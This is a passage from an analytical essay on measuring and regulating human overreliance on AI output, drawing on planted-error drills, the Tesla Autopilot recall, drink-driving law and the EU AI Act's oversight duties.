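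Drills have other drawbacks. Staff may become anxious if they know their software might trick them at any moment. They may start to distrust good advice, or switch to an AI tool that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend a conversation after each drill to explain its purpose. They also outline a trial with at least 150 medical students to find out whether one or two drills with feedback reduce overreliance, but report no results. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for using drills to measure overreliance is stronger than the case for using them to reduce it.

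### Review times and overrides

Employers can also look for signs of overreliance in data they already have, such as review times. Someone who approves a ten-page report after four seconds can't have read it. Timing staff is a form of surveillance, though, and long review times prove little because staff can leave a page open without reading it.

Override rates are similarly ambiguous. The reviewer in the worked example overrode the AI 23 times and was right in eight cases. Another reviewer with the same override rate might be right every time, which would raise accuracy to 91.5%. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to errors. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment in which education experts who reviewed grading recommendations softened harsh ones more when told that an AI system had made them than when told that a person had.

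An override rate becomes informative when an organisation knows the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 40 of 200 cases and the reviewer overrides it in only 23, the reviewer must have accepted at least 17 wrong outputs, even if every override was correct. The true number in the worked example is 32, well above this minimum. But an employer can calculate the minimum from ordinary records and an independent check of a sample, without timing or tricking anyone. Once staff know about the calculation, however, they can easily game it by rejecting outputs at random to meet any override target.

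### Whether better AI will end the problem

These measures might seem pointless if AI will soon make so few mistakes that people can safely accept whatever it tells them. In some tasks, ignoring the AI may already do more harm than relying on it too much. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. In 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

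In 1,000 emergency cases like these, a doctor who ignored the system would make 335 more wrong diagnoses than one who accepted everything it suggested. If the doctor's errors were unrelated to the system's, the doctor who ignored it would avoid about 92 of the system's mistakes but miss about 427 diagnoses that it got right. Yet a hospital that measured only how often doctors accept the system's wrong diagnoses would give that doctor a perfect score.

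These figures show the harm underreliance could do, but results in real hospitals may differ. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and that the comparison did not include them. Still, the advantage doesn't depend much on Microsoft's arrangement of agents, since GPT-5 with a short prompt was right in 78.9% of the complex cases. Microsoft plans to test the system at a hospital in Boston and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

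Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the remaining errors will be harder to catch, as Bainbridge's irony suggests, and that people will still need to oversee AI for legal and social reasons. A large enough improvement in AI can outweigh the added difficulty of catching errors, but perhaps not if people use the better AI for many more decisions. If people accept an error in 10% of decisions with the old system, they accept 100 errors in 1,000 decisions a month. If a new system lowers the share to 2% but people use it for 20,000 decisions a month, they accept 400. The remaining errors might also be more serious.

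Better AI also makes overreliance harder to measure. If the AI in the worked example were wrong in only two of the 200 decisions, and the reviewer's first answer were right in one of those, relative self-reliance could only be 0% or 100%. Planted errors would provide more cases, but they would soon outnumber the real ones. With one planted error in every 1,000 emails and one real error in every 10,000, ten out of 11 errors would be planted. Doctors might then learn to recognise the hospital's tests instead of the AI's mistakes. When an AI diagnoses better than the doctors who check it, a hospital may have to wait for a biopsy or an autopsy to find out whether the AI or the doctor was right.

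Measures based on wrong advice also miss overreliance in decisions that people shouldn't delegate at all. If a judge let a very accurate AI choose every sentence, these measures might show no overreliance. To count such cases, someone must first decide which decisions judges have to make themselves.

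## Whether regulation needs a precise measure

Researchers can measure overreliance fairly well only when somebody knows the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues think this holds back regulations, which "cannot be effectively implemented without precise metrics" that show when and where people overrely. They don't explain what regulators would use the metrics for. An inspector might need one to prove that a hospital has broken a rule. Legislators might need one to decide what the rule should require, such as how many minutes a doctor must have for each case. A government might need one a few years later to find out whether the rule has reduced overreliance. A rule may need a measure for some of these purposes but not others.

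### What inspectors check under different rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A performance standard sets a result and lets firms decide how to achieve it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces this idea to Hammurabi's laws in ancient Babylon. A design standard, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, prescribes equipment or working methods. A management duty applies earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must identify its own risks, decide how to control them, and usually keep records that an inspector can read.

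Governments can also leave firms alone until someone suffers harm and then let courts award compensation. Or they can ban a use, either entirely or until an authority approves it. The table shows what each kind of rule might look like for overreliance.

| Kind of rule | Example | What an inspector or court must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Reviewers must catch at least 80% of planted errors | The share they catch |
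| Design standard | Software must show its sources beside each answer | Whether the sources appear |
| Management duty | A hospital must find out where its staff may overrely on AI, and act on what it finds | Whether the plan is adequate and staff follow it |
| Liability after harm | A hospital must compensate a patient for an AI error that a careful doctor would have caught | The harm, its cause and the carelessness |
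| Ban or prior approval | Judges may not let AI choose a sentence | Whether a judge did so |

Only the performance standard requires an inspector to measure overreliance. Prior approval may also require a measurement if, as Green proposes, an agency must test people and the algorithm together before adopting it. The claim by Ibrahim and colleagues is therefore true for only a minority of rules, if it is read as a claim about proving a breach.

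Coglianese and Lazer also argue that performance standards suit problems where the government can easily measure results, while design standards suit industries in which firms resemble each other and technology changes slowly. When neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management duties, because firms know their own operations better than inspectors do. Overreliance on AI meets neither condition, because no good measure of it exists, law firms and hospitals use chatbots in very different ways, and developers replace the models every few months. On this analysis, the lack of a good measure is a reason to choose a different kind of rule rather than to doubt that rules can work.

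The main example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but firms sometimes have to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry firms to map their production, find the points where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, and record whether they stay within it. If a firm's records show that an oven ran too cool and nobody corrected it, an inspector can act without finding any bacteria. Similarly, a hospital could limit how many AI-drafted reports a doctor approves in a day, and an inspector could check the log of approvals against that limit. The hospital's limit would be harder to set, though, because nobody yet knows how many reports a doctor can approve before she stops reading them, whereas microbiologists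 can tell a food company which temperature kills Salmonella.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They consider uniform design rules and performance tests unrealistic for AI as a whole, because people use it for too many purposes and its risks vary too much. They make an exception for narrow products, such as a car with AI-assisted brakes, which can undergo the same test as any other car.

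### Hours at the wheel and alcohol in the blood

The United States has limited truck drivers' hours since the late 1930s. Drivers of goods vehicles may now drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off. The limit doesn't depend on how tired they are, so a driver can exceed it while wide awake or be exhausted after six hours and still be within it. Enforcing the rule requires measuring only time, which is much easier to record than fatigue.

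Legislators have limited truck drivers' hours without knowing precisely how long a person can drive safely. A 2003 reform in the United States raised the driving limit from 10 hours to 11 and lengthened the rest period, while the European Union normally allows nine hours a day. Both enforce their limits, though these still differ by two hours after decades of research on tired drivers.

A comparable rule for AI would cap workloads. The benefits officer in the earlier example needs 20 minutes to process and check a claim, so she can check every claim in an eight-hour day if she handles no more than 24. A regulator could enforce that cap using the agency's records. But the cap would help her less than the hours limit helps drivers. Long driving tires nearly everyone, so shorter hours reduce the danger directly. A smaller workload gives the officer time to check, but she may still accept a recommendation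 without reading it, even at the start of the day.

A rule that inspectors can easily enforce may still fail to achieve its purpose. Truck drivers could easily falsify their paper records of hours, so from December 2017 the United States required most long-haul trucks to carry devices that record driving time automatically. The economists Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that violations of the hours limits then fell, but crashes did not. Small firms, which the change affected most, had more violations for unsafe driving such as speeding, perhaps because their drivers were hurrying to finish before their hours ran out. The rule would have looked like a success if the authorities had recorded only driving time, but they also recorded crashes and speeding.

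Drink-driving law is the best precedent for Ibrahim and colleagues' argument. Before 1967, British prosecutors had to show that alcohol had impaired a person's ability to drive properly, relying on how the driver had walked and talked and on a doctor's opinion. The Road Safety Act of 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, and introduced roadside breath tests. About 1,150 fewer people died on British roads the following year. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that casualties fell most on weekend nights, when people drink most, which makes it likely that the law caused much of the drop. He also found that the effect faded within a few years, apparently because drivers realised how seldom the police tested anyone.

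Blood alcohol was a good measure for the British law, both for proving the offence and for choosing the limit. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, Robert Borkenstein and his colleagues had compared the blood alcohol of drivers in crashes with that of other drivers who passed the same places at similar times, to estimate how crash risk rises with blood alcohol. No similar estimate exists for people who review AI output. Researchers could probably produce one for a narrow task, for example by recording how many planted errors radiologists miss at different workloads, but the result wouldn't apply to lawyers.

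Overreliance is also harder to prove than drunk driving. Alcohol stays in a driver's blood for hours after the drive, but a careful approval and a careless one leave the same click in the log. A blood alcohol level also means the same thing on every road, whereas accepting an answer unchecked might be sensible if the question is trivial and reckless if it concerns a drug dose.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

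Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall is closer to AI oversight, because the defect concerned how well the cars kept drivers attentive. Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether the system did enough to make drivers do this.

The investigation behind NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) examined 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 that had too little data or weren't relevant, for instance because the other driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Specialists in human behaviour then assessed the controls, and investigators compared Autopilot with other manufacturers'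 systems. They found that Autopilot inspired more confidence than its rivals because it took more control of the car and was easy to switch on, while its checks on the driver's attention were weak. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its models with Autopilot, about two million cars. Crash records, expert judgement and a comparison with similar products were enough for NHTSA to make its case for the recall. It did so without a figure for how often drivers stop paying attention or a minimum level of attention that a car must ensure. A regulator could use the same kinds of evidence against a chatbot or coding tool whose users accept many more errors than users of competing products.

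It has been harder to establish whether the remedy works. Tesla sent the cars a software update that enlarged some warnings, checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (May 2024) listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no change in when the warnings began. The update also added a way to switch Autopilot on that was meant to prevent confusion about which functions were active, but owners had to enable this option themselves and could turn it off while driving. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

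The 20 crashes don't show that the update failed, because the crash rate depends on how far the updated cars had driven. Suppose cars used to have 20 such crashes for every 100 million miles on Autopilot. After the update, 20 crashes in 200 million miles would mean the rate had halved, and 20 in 50 million would mean it had doubled. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without Autopilot and with and without the update, along with the number of warnings drivers received. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on people and whether it had predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent.

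According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or about 99%, had received the remedy by January 2026. This precise figure shows that Tesla delivered the software, not that drivers watch the road. In March 2026, NHTSA also escalated a separate investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. The agency was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions in which the software did not quickly alert drivers to take over, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). An attentive driver might have noticed the danger anyway, but attention matters more when a system hands over late.

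Regulators of office AI would have a harder job than NHTSA. A crash is hard to overlook, the car records whether Autopilot was on, and manufacturers have to report many crashes to the government. Nobody reports wrongly refused benefit claims to a regulator, and the claimants may not know that AI was involved. Drivers also have one simple duty, to watch the road constantly, whereas no sensible rule would require chatbot users to verify every sentence. Even for cars, NHTSA's method worked only after hundreds of crashes.

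### False threats in airport luggage

Aviation authorities can check whether their screeners are alert without waiting for an attack. Since the early 2000s, American and European airports have used threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the software then reveals that the picture was false. It also records every picture the screener misses. Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills for AI that work in much the same way. This method comes close to what Ibrahim and colleagues ask for, since it measures vigilance during normal work and an authority could set a minimum score.

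However, the X-ray scores cover only part of airport security. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, years after the software had come into use. Those tests also involved body scanners and searches by hand, so the X-ray scores may have been accurate, but a regulator who looked only at them could have missed a serious weakness elsewhere at the checkpoint. Similarly, a hospital could score well on catching errors planted in letters while its doctors accept whatever a chatbot tells them about drug interactions.

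The false threats also change the behaviour they measure. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Real bombs are extremely rare, so screeners who regularly see false ones will probably look harder. This makes the score a poor guide to how screeners would perform without the software, but it makes passengers safer. Planted errors might help reviewers of AI output for the same reason, although they would need to be fairly frequent.

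A gun looks much the same at every airport, so an authority can supply all of them with one set of test images. But whether an error in a letter to a patient is convincing depends on the patient. A regulator could still assemble a standard set for a narrow task such as reading mammograms. It couldn't assemble one for private conversations, and it would be wrong to give people false advice about their marriages to see whether they follow it.

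### When duties turn into paperwork

The best argument for a metric is that a duty without one may change only the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms have an incentive to treat planning as a paper exercise when a good plan would be expensive to carry out. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan. Inspectors can't enforce vague planning criteria consistently, and some may interpret them in the firm's favour. But if the criteria are very detailed, firms lose the freedom to adapt them, which was the reason for choosing a management duty.

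Two hospitals might each submit a 40-page plan with a training course, a disclaimer on every screen and a named person in charge of oversight. At one hospital, doctors catch 80% of the AI's serious errors, and at the other 30%. An inspector who reads only the plans will rate the hospitals equally. If the first hospital does better because it spent money to reduce its doctors' workload, the inspection won't reward that spending, and other hospitals will have a reason to copy the cheaper approach.

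This worry is especially serious for overreliance because many sensible measures, from on-screen reminders to lessons about ChatGPT, have disappointed in experiments. A duty to "take appropriate measures" will produce some measures that achieve nothing. Unless somebody tracks the results, the regulator won't know which ones to stop recommending.

Yet management duties have had good results in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states that required firms to plan for preventing it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules took effect. Researchers could detect these improvements because they had data on pollution and illness that didn't come from the firms' plans. Inspectors could enforce the rules without a precise measure, but governments needed some measure of the outcome to learn that the rules worked. Ibrahim and colleagues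 are right on this point, since the nearest equivalent for overreliance is a collection of incidents that someone happened to notice and report.

A rough measure of overreliance can be enough for regulation. Suppose a regulator plants 1,000 errors across a sample of hospitals before a rule takes effect and another 1,000 a year later, and the share that doctors miss falls from 40% to 30%. If the results are independent, the true drop is probably between six and 14 percentage points. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, both percentages are too low, but the drop is still informative as long as the planted errors are equally easy to spot in both years. The regulator would also need to compare hospitals covered by the rule with hospitals that aren't, because the AI and the doctors will have changed in the meantime.

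Governments can combine a duty with a measure. The Department of Agriculture requires the plans and also tests some meat for E. coli and Salmonella. It takes too few samples for the tests to protect the public by themselves, but the results give inspectors something to compare with a firm's paperwork. A regulator could use planted errors the same way, testing a few workplaces each year and examining the plans of those that do badly.

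### When a measure becomes a target

A measure can become less reliable once people face consequences for the result. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to people's more general tendency to improve a number without improving what it was supposed to represent.

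A hospital that has to show that its doctors catch 90% of planted errors could meet the target by planting absurd ones, such as a dose measured in kilograms, or by telling doctors to reject anything they feel unsure about. A developer required to get users to open sources could shorten its product's answers so that users have to click to learn anything. Coglianese and Crum describe a related failure of fixed rules. If a law forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes.

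Some measures are harder to game than others. Drivers can't lower their blood alcohol without becoming more sober, so the drink-driving limit has remained useful for decades. Truck drivers can stay within their legal driving hours by driving faster. A regulator should therefore look for measures that firms can't easily improve except by reducing overreliance. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch comes fairly close, if an outside body chooses the errors, staff can't recognise them, and the regulator also counts how often reviewers reject sound answers. Firms can easily increase review times and the number of completed training courses without reducing overreliance.

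Goodhart's law also gives regulators a reason not to use some measures for enforcement. A hospital that fears a fine will try to improve its score by any means, while one in an anonymous survey has less reason to. The survey couldn't prove that a particular hospital broke the rule, but it could show whether the rule works, and that is where measurement is hardest to replace.

### Whether to act before the metrics exist

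Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent governments from getting that evidence. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action. They also warn that policy based only on existing evidence neglects harms that are hard to study. For example, developers can stop a language model from insulting a group of people relatively easily, but subtler prejudice in its associations persists. Deskilling and emotional dependence are also hard to study. A government that regulated only what it could measure would address court cases invented by AI but neglect people who gradually lose the ability to write or decide without it.

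Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and document the results. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including incident reports, monitoring after release, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors, so that writing empty reports carries a legal risk.

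The Tesla case supports them. NHTSA could demand weekly mileage and warning counts because an existing law lets it request such information from manufacturers, a power university researchers don't have. A regulator with similar power over AI companies could find out how often users open sources or how quickly they approve an agent's plans, and researchers could use those data to develop better measures.

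Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that process rules have little downside. They answer the complaint about burdens by noting that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what such rules would require. That answer would not cover a dental practice that uses a chatbot to answer patients, if a similar duty applied to it. Producing reports that nobody reads would also waste effort. And although industries have abused the demand for evidence, some demands are reasonable. If a law in 2020 had required AI systems to explain their answers, it would have sounded sensible, but experiments from that period suggest that it would often have left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. It makes sense to test a particular on-screen feature before a rule requires it.

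Ibrahim and colleagues cite this same paper in answering the objection that there is little evidence of overreliance. They write that society can't afford to wait for widespread problems before acting, especially where the harm develops slowly. But they also claim that regulation can't be effective without precise metrics, although by their own account researchers still lack valid ones for language models. A government that took that claim literally would postpone its rules until the metrics were ready, which is the kind of delay Casper and colleagues warn against.

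The two passages are compatible if the first is mainly a call for researchers and developers to act, and the second is about how well a law works after it has passed. A legislature could then require companies to report incidents and share data now, and add stricter requirements when better metrics exist. But regulation would then come before the metrics and help produce them, which is nearly the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

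## What existing AI laws require, and how they could be enforced

Legislators in the European Union and California passed laws that deal with overreliance before there was a way to measure it. The EU's AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time an EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias, and they find it odd that the Act mentions no others. The Act requires providers to help people stay aware of the bias, but it is much less clear how an authority could show that a provider had failed to do this.

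### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, such as assessing benefit claims, screening job applicants and helping judges interpret the law. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The benefits officer's software would count as high-risk, but Moltbook's coding tool, a lawyer's chatbot and a relationship-advice chatbot generally would not.

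*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 14(4)(b), they must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. This awareness is harder for an inspector to check than a stop button because it is a state of mind.

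Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This might have prevented the wrongful arrest in Detroit, if the second person had not just copied the first. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if legislators consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply in cases where a false match can send someone to jail.

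Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and to give them the necessary support. An inspector could check the overseers' qualifications and whether their employer lets them overrule the system. Support could include enough time for each case. The benefits officer with a target of 80 claims a day needs 20 minutes for each claim but has only six. An inspector could establish this from the agency's records without knowing how many wrong recommendations she accepts. The agency might answer that Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

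The maximum fine for most breaches of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small companies. Each EU country decides whether and how much to fine public authorities, so a benefits agency or police force might pay nothing. But people affected by a decision can complain to the supervising authority and ask the deployer to explain the AI's role. Deployers must also tell these people about the use of AI, which could reveal some errors that nobody would otherwise report.

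### What changed in 2026

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervising authorities. The duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. No authority can fine anyone for breaching Article 14 or Article 26 until the duties apply.

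The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to new customers for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Tools built on language models may lose the exemption sooner if replacing the language model counts as a significant change.

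Legislators also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level for anyone. Legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general rules on market surveillance did, so authorities had no real opportunity to enforce the original version.

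An inspector can still check whether a company offered its staff a course or guidance, but will find it hard to object if the staff learnt nothing from it. The trials in Estonia and France suggest that the content of a lesson matters a lot, but Article 4 does not specify it. The Commission must publish practical examples, which could include practice with planted errors. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law.

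The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change, but the Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 14. These could clarify whether "support" includes enough time to check.

### A duty on the provider, a bias at the deployer

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to create awareness does not match the causes of the bias. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, task difficulty, the social environment and interface design. The provider controls only the system's design and its instructions. The deployer controls much of the rest, and the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The company that supplies the benefits officer's software can put a reminder on her screen but did not set her target.

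Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to European product safety law, which concentrates on whoever puts a product on the market. They propose correcting it by reading Articles 14 and 26(2) together. Since Article 14 mentions automation bias, the training and support that overseers need under Article 26(2) should include awareness of it. Deployers would then be responsible for the causes they control. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading plausible, but a court might not adopt it. The reading would also cover only awareness, a limit they criticise in the Act itself, and would leave out measures such as lowering workload, which can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

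The Act can also constrain deployers indirectly, through the provider's instructions, which can specify oversight measures and which Article 26 requires deployers to follow. If the instructions limited each officer to 24 claims a day, an agency that demanded 80 would breach the Act, and its own records would prove it. But the software company has little reason to set such a limit, because an agency that buys the software to save staff time will prefer a supplier whose instructions require less of it.

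Providers may also choose the cheapest way to comply, which is a notice explaining automation bias and its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this. They argue that a notice is not enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so providers should have to reduce the bias. Experiments such as Skitka's support their doubts about notices. Their legal argument is weaker, because legislators could have required providers to reduce the bias but instead wrote "remain aware".

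A provider could also lead overseers to rely too little on its system. Article 14(4)(b) mentions only over-relying, so a provider that fears a fine could express so much doubt about its system that overseers reject correct outputs along with wrong ones. This would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as machines do not take over the decision. That choice is easier to defend when the overseer is a judge than when the overseer is a doctor whose software diagnoses better than she does.

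Article 14 does not apply to a system whose use is on the Annex III list if the provider concludes under Article 6(3) that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only reviews a decision a person has already made. No authority reviews this assessment before the launch. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people can overrely on a system that is meant only to support them, and propose requiring providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before they can use the exception.

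The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow this gap. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), they confirm that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A provider therefore can't avoid the duties merely by having a recruiter click to confirm each rejection. Providers can still use the exception in Article 6(3), but they must document their reasons, and authorities can ask to see them. The draft covers only classification. Bollard, King and colleagues explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on how to comply will follow.

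### Proving that an overseer overrelied

Suppose an official approves a wrong AI recommendation to refuse benefits, and the claimant complains. That one approval is very weak evidence that the official was careless. If an attentive official accepts 30% of wrong recommendations and a careless one accepts 60%, the careless official is only twice as likely to accept any given one. But if the records show that the official accepted 12 out of 20 wrong recommendations, that result is about 47 times as likely with a careless official as with an attentive one.

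Laux and Ruschemeier see the same obstacle, since psychologists usually need many observations to establish a bias, while a legal case may concern a single decision. Recreating the official's work as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive. A standard test might help one day, but the best-known test for unconscious prejudice, the Implicit Association Test, is a discouraging precedent, because psychologists still disagree about how well it predicts behaviour. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the working conditions. An expert could look at what the overseers had learnt about automation bias, or check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention. Much of the evidence would come from the documentation and logs that the Act requires.

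Overreliance is even harder to prove when nobody knows the correct decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool that, according to its provider, selects candidates from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool chooses three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's limit. An overseer who approves the list may have relied too much on the tool, or may have noticed that one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's limit does not settle whether the list is unfair, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. Court judgments have no independent answer to check against, since only another legal procedure can establish that a judgment was wrong.

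Planted errors would solve part of this problem. If a tool summarises a CV and turns ten years of experience into two, that is a mistake on any view of fairness, and an inspector could check whether recruiters notice it. The test would not show whether they notice discrimination. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. Its presence alone should not be enough proof, because no known measure removes overreliance completely. Comparing similar workplaces would be fairer, much as NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems.

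Data protection law gives people another way to challenge a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions, but Green thinks a single human click can satisfy this rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to satisfy this way, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. It ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's decision depends heavily on it, even if a bank employee formally makes the bank's decision. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

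The Court accepted "almost all" as a rough agreement rate, without requiring a more precise figure or proof that a particular bank employee was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. But an agreement rate can't distinguish overreliance from justified reliance, since a bank may follow the scores because they are accurate.

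### A standard still in draft

Harmonised standards translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications. Providers don't have to follow them, but a system that meets the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the law. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep their measures up to date. Testing every oversight arrangement for bias might be the best way to do this, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would want to require something so expensive. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes of bias and remedies for it that psychologists have verified.

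A reference to research would help an authority reject measures that have failed in experiments, such as a permanent notice. It would help less in choosing good ones, because experiments often disagree and few involve the kinds of staff who will oversee high-risk systems. A measure could pass a checklist and still do nothing in a particular office. Laux and Ruschemeier also acknowledge that industry may gain too much influence over standards.

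The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and gave the public until 7 October to comment (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's contents list includes a clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause suggests that the drafters are more ambitious than Laux and Ruschemeier expected, although the two clauses together take up less than a page. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers and how to keep the people who check biometric matches independent of each other. How useful the testing clause is will depend on whether providers must test the kind of people who will do the work, under a realistic workload, and on what happens if those people miss too many errors.

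The public comments may come too late to change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure for AI standards. If members of the European standards bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, they skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a weak testing clause could stay in force for years.

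The timetable is also tight. The quality management standard was about to enter public enquiry in October 2025. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the oversight standard also takes about a year, it will take effect only a few months before the Annex III duties apply. Meanwhile, some national authorities have issued their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AESIA.

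### Companion chatbots in California and China

The AI Act's oversight duties do little for people who depend on a chatbot for company. California addressed this kind of dependence in SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) lists the exclusions, including chatbots used only for customer service or technical help. A general-purpose chatbot can be hard to classify because the same person may use it for both coding and emotional support.

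Companies that run companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to AI if users might otherwise think it is a person. The companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and report on it annually from 2027. If they know a user is under 18, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break, as Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* explains. An inspector could check this by opening a child's account and using it for three hours. This would show whether the reminder appears, but not whether children pay attention to it.

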